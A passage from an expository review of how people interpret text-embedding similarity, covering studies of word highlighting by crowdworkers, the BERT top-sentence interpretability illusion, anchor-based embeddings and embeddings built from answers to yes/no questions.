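People may misjudge single words and still work better with highlights than without them. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* by asking crowdworkers to decide whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults, whether it involved technology for online social contact, or whether a product review was about a book.

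The highlights were passages that other crowdworkers, not an attribution method, had marked as supporting their answers. Two researchers judged which of these would help a reader decide. In the first experiment, 1,337 workers saw documents with no highlights, with all the available highlights combined, or with a controlled mixture in which none, a third, two thirds or all of the documents had useful highlights.

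Good highlights saved time but did not make people significantly more accurate. When all highlights were useful, the median time for the question about books fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. Median accuracy was 0.94 with or without them. For the question about older adults, highlights saved no significant time, perhaps because phrases such as "aged 60 and older" are easy to spot without them.

Highlights also saved a lot of time in a second experiment, which used only long abstracts and the harder question about technology. With useful highlights in 83 per cent of documents, the median time fell from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds with six documents per page, and from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds with more pages of three documents each. Median accuracy stayed at 0.67. On the six-document pages, 41 per cent of the workers assigned to highlights went ahead with the task, compared with 23 per cent of those without.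 The few who went ahead without highlights may have been unusually committed, which would make the highlights look less helpful for accuracy than they were.

For the question about books, workers were least accurate when only a third of the documents had useful highlights. They did significantly worse than workers who saw no highlights or only useless ones. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people who see only useless highlights learn to ignore them, while people who see a mixture have no clear sign that they should.

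Their results for the question about technology make this explanation less convincing. The table gives the F1 scores of the workers' answers for documents with misleading highlights and for documents with good highlights.

| Documents with useful highlights | F1 with misleading highlights | F1 with good highlights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | |
| a third | 0.178 | 0.731 |
| two thirds | 0.551 | 0.725 |
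| all | | 0.744 |

Without highlights, the F1 score was 0.717. If the workers in the first row had learned to ignore the colours, they should have scored close to that, but they scored less than half as high. They also took only 18.5 seconds per document, compared with 32.5 seconds without highlights, so some of them may have read little beyond the coloured passage. The comparison isn't perfect, because documents that attract misleading highlights may be harder to begin with.

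In a third experiment, three language programs chose the highlights. The researchers judged between 18 and 62 per cent of them useful, depending on the program and the question. For all three questions, each program's highlights led to a lower F1 score than no highlights. One program always looked for a passage to answer the question, even in documents that contained no answer. Word highlights can have the same fault if a program stretches its colour scale so that the strongest score in each pair of texts is always dark red. Two unrelated texts will then seem to have an important match.

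Combining the highlights of several people worked better. The display highlighted a word only if at least a third of the people who had marked the document had chosen it, and used a darker shade when more people had chosen it. F1 scores were slightly higher with these highlights than with none for all three questions. Combining the highlights of the three programs raised F1 above the score without highlights only for the question about older adults, by 0.002. Combining highlights helps when mistakes are rare and independent, which may not be true of the mistakes attribution methods make.

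In these experiments, "useful" means helpful for answering the question, which is different from faithful. A faithful highlight on a letterhead would not help an officer sort letters by subject, and might lead to wrong answers, but it would be the most valuable highlight for an engineer checking why the encoder groups those letters.

### Patterns in the top-ranked sentences

People sometimes explain a direction in an embedding space by reading the texts that lie furthest along it, rather than by colouring words. If the ten documents at the right-hand edge of a map are all about tennis, a reader may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the horizontal axis represents tennis.

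Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that readers can easily be misled when they interpret a coordinate from its top-ranked sentences. They embedded 624,712 sentences with an ordinary BERT model, using the vector of its start marker. They chose some of the 768 coordinates at random and listed the ten sentences with the highest values on each. For comparison, they did the same for random directions, which have no special role in the model, and drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

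| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a single coordinate (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top of a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators saw patterns as often for random directions as for the model's own coordinates, so seeing a pattern is not evidence that a direction has a meaning. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the sets even when the sentences were random.

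The patterns also changed with the collection of texts. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out or handing over objects. On average, each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

The top sentences do have something in common, but this is because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge in any direction tend to be similar. The direction itself is not the reason. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies at the edge when the collection changes.

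Some directions seem to carry a more general meaning. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent along each coordinate. This was true in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of the token-coordinate pairs, far more than chance would produce. But such trends are hard to see in ten sentences, which usually share several other features.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used few annotated sets and did not test encoders trained for embeddings, whose directions may be more meaningful. Their result still matters for highlights whose target is a position along a direction. A method might correctly find the words that move a question along coordinate 221, but if the program mislabels that coordinate as "songs", readers will misunderstand the highlights. Before naming a direction, a developer should look at its top texts in a second collection and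 compare them with the top texts for a few random directions.

### Similarity scores for named aspects

Another alternative to highlighting words is to show readers a few named similarity scores. Two letters about a cycle lane, one in favour and one against, might score high for topic and low for opinion, which would explain a middling overall score. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, mention earlier work by Juri Opitz and Anette Frank that connected the numbers in an embedding to measures of similarity between graphs of sentence meaning.

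Naming the aspects can reduce accuracy. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses embeddings in which each number is a text's similarity to one of several hundred fixed "anchor" texts, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. A paper about antennas, for instance, gets high values for anchors about antennas and a low one for an anchor about extracting names from text. With 500 anchors and an encoder called AnglE, these embeddings had an average correlation with human similarity ratings of 82.8, compared with 85.9 for AnglE's ordinary embeddings.

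They then replaced the general similarity to each anchor with four separate similarities, from encoders trained on grammar, meaning, sentiment and inference between sentences. On three of the datasets, this version averaged 61.4, about 19 points below the 80.8 averaged by the general version with the same 200 anchors. Some of the gap may be due to weaker encoders. The experiment did not test whether the "sentiment" similarity responds only to sentiment.

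### Embeddings made of answers to questions

A different design gives every number in the embedding a meaning that anyone can read. A language model writes thousands of yes/no questions, such as "Does the input mention time?", and a text's embedding is its list of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. To explain why two texts are similar, a program lists the questions with the answer "yes" for both. The number of such questions is

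$$\text{cognitive load}=\sum_i u_i v_i,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the two texts' answers to question $i$. The table gives figures from Wang and colleagues for pairs of sentences. QAEmb-MBQA and CQG-MBQA are two question-based systems, and the second chooses questions that separate groups of similar texts. The accuracy column is the average rank correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

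| Embedding | Numbers per text | Accuracy | Cognitive load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 6 |
| QAEmb-MBQA | 10,654 | 65.2 | 1,467 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 449 |
| CQG-MBQA with fewer questions (estimate) | 1,000 | 75.2 | 43 |
| 500 anchor texts, rounded to 0 or 1 | 500 | 75.9 | 14 |
| AnglE, ordinary embedding | 1,024 | 85.9 | |

These reading loads are hard to compare, because a question takes longer to read than a word, and an anchor text usually takes longer still. At ten words each, 449 questions come to about 4,500 words. Reading them would take nearly twenty minutes, while the two sentences whose similarity they explain take a few seconds.

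The measure also leaves out the questions on which the texts differ. If the program compares the answers by cosine similarity, two texts that share 10 yeses have a similarity of 0.83 when each has 12 yeses in total, but only 0.25 when each has 40, although the load is 10 in both cases. To understand why a similarity is low, a reader would also need to see the questions answered "yes" for only one of the texts.

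Oda and colleagues give readers less to read by arranging the questions in levels, from general to specific. They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 groups, then split each group into five, and so on for four levels. At each level, a language model writes questions that distinguish each group from the others. The program then links each specific question to the more general question it most nearly implies. If the answer is yes for both texts on several specific questions linked to the same general question, the reader sees only the general question.

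The table gives the accuracy at each level. Clustering and search use their own measures, and higher is better for both.

| Embedding | Questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE, ordinary embedding | | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

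The most detailed level is less than seven points behind AnglE on sentence similarity but more than 24 points behind on search, where it scores well below the 43.2 that BM25 reaches by matching words. The researchers recommend the third level as the best balance, since the fourth adds much more load but little accuracy. The links to general questions leave readers with fewer questions to check. They don't affect accuracy, because the program still computes similarity from the specific answers.

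The general questions sometimes summarize the specific ones poorly. In one example, where both texts are about low blood pressure, the program replaces a question about whether the information relates to health with one about whether the article discusses "physical or anatomical concepts". An automatic check found that, for many pairs of levels, a little over two thirds of the specific questions implied the general ones. In the other cases, readers may get a false idea of what the two texts share.

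A list of shared answers shows exactly how part of the similarity was calculated, much like the matched words in ColBERT. But small networks compute those answers from an ordinary embedding. If that embedding reflects a letterhead, the answer to "Is the letter about cycling?" might be "yes" because of the letterhead, and finding this out would again require word scores or deletions. Accuracy was also best when the program counted an answer as "yes" at any probability above 0.3, so many of the yeses on a reader's list could be answers that the network rated as more likely to be "no".

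Oda and colleagues say their questions still need fuller human evaluation, and Wang and colleagues say the same of interpretable embeddings in general. The cognitive load metric counts what a reader would have to inspect, but it doesn't measure whether the reader then understands the similarity. An experiment could test this by giving one group shared questions and another highlighted words, then asking both to predict how a small edit to one text would change the similarity.
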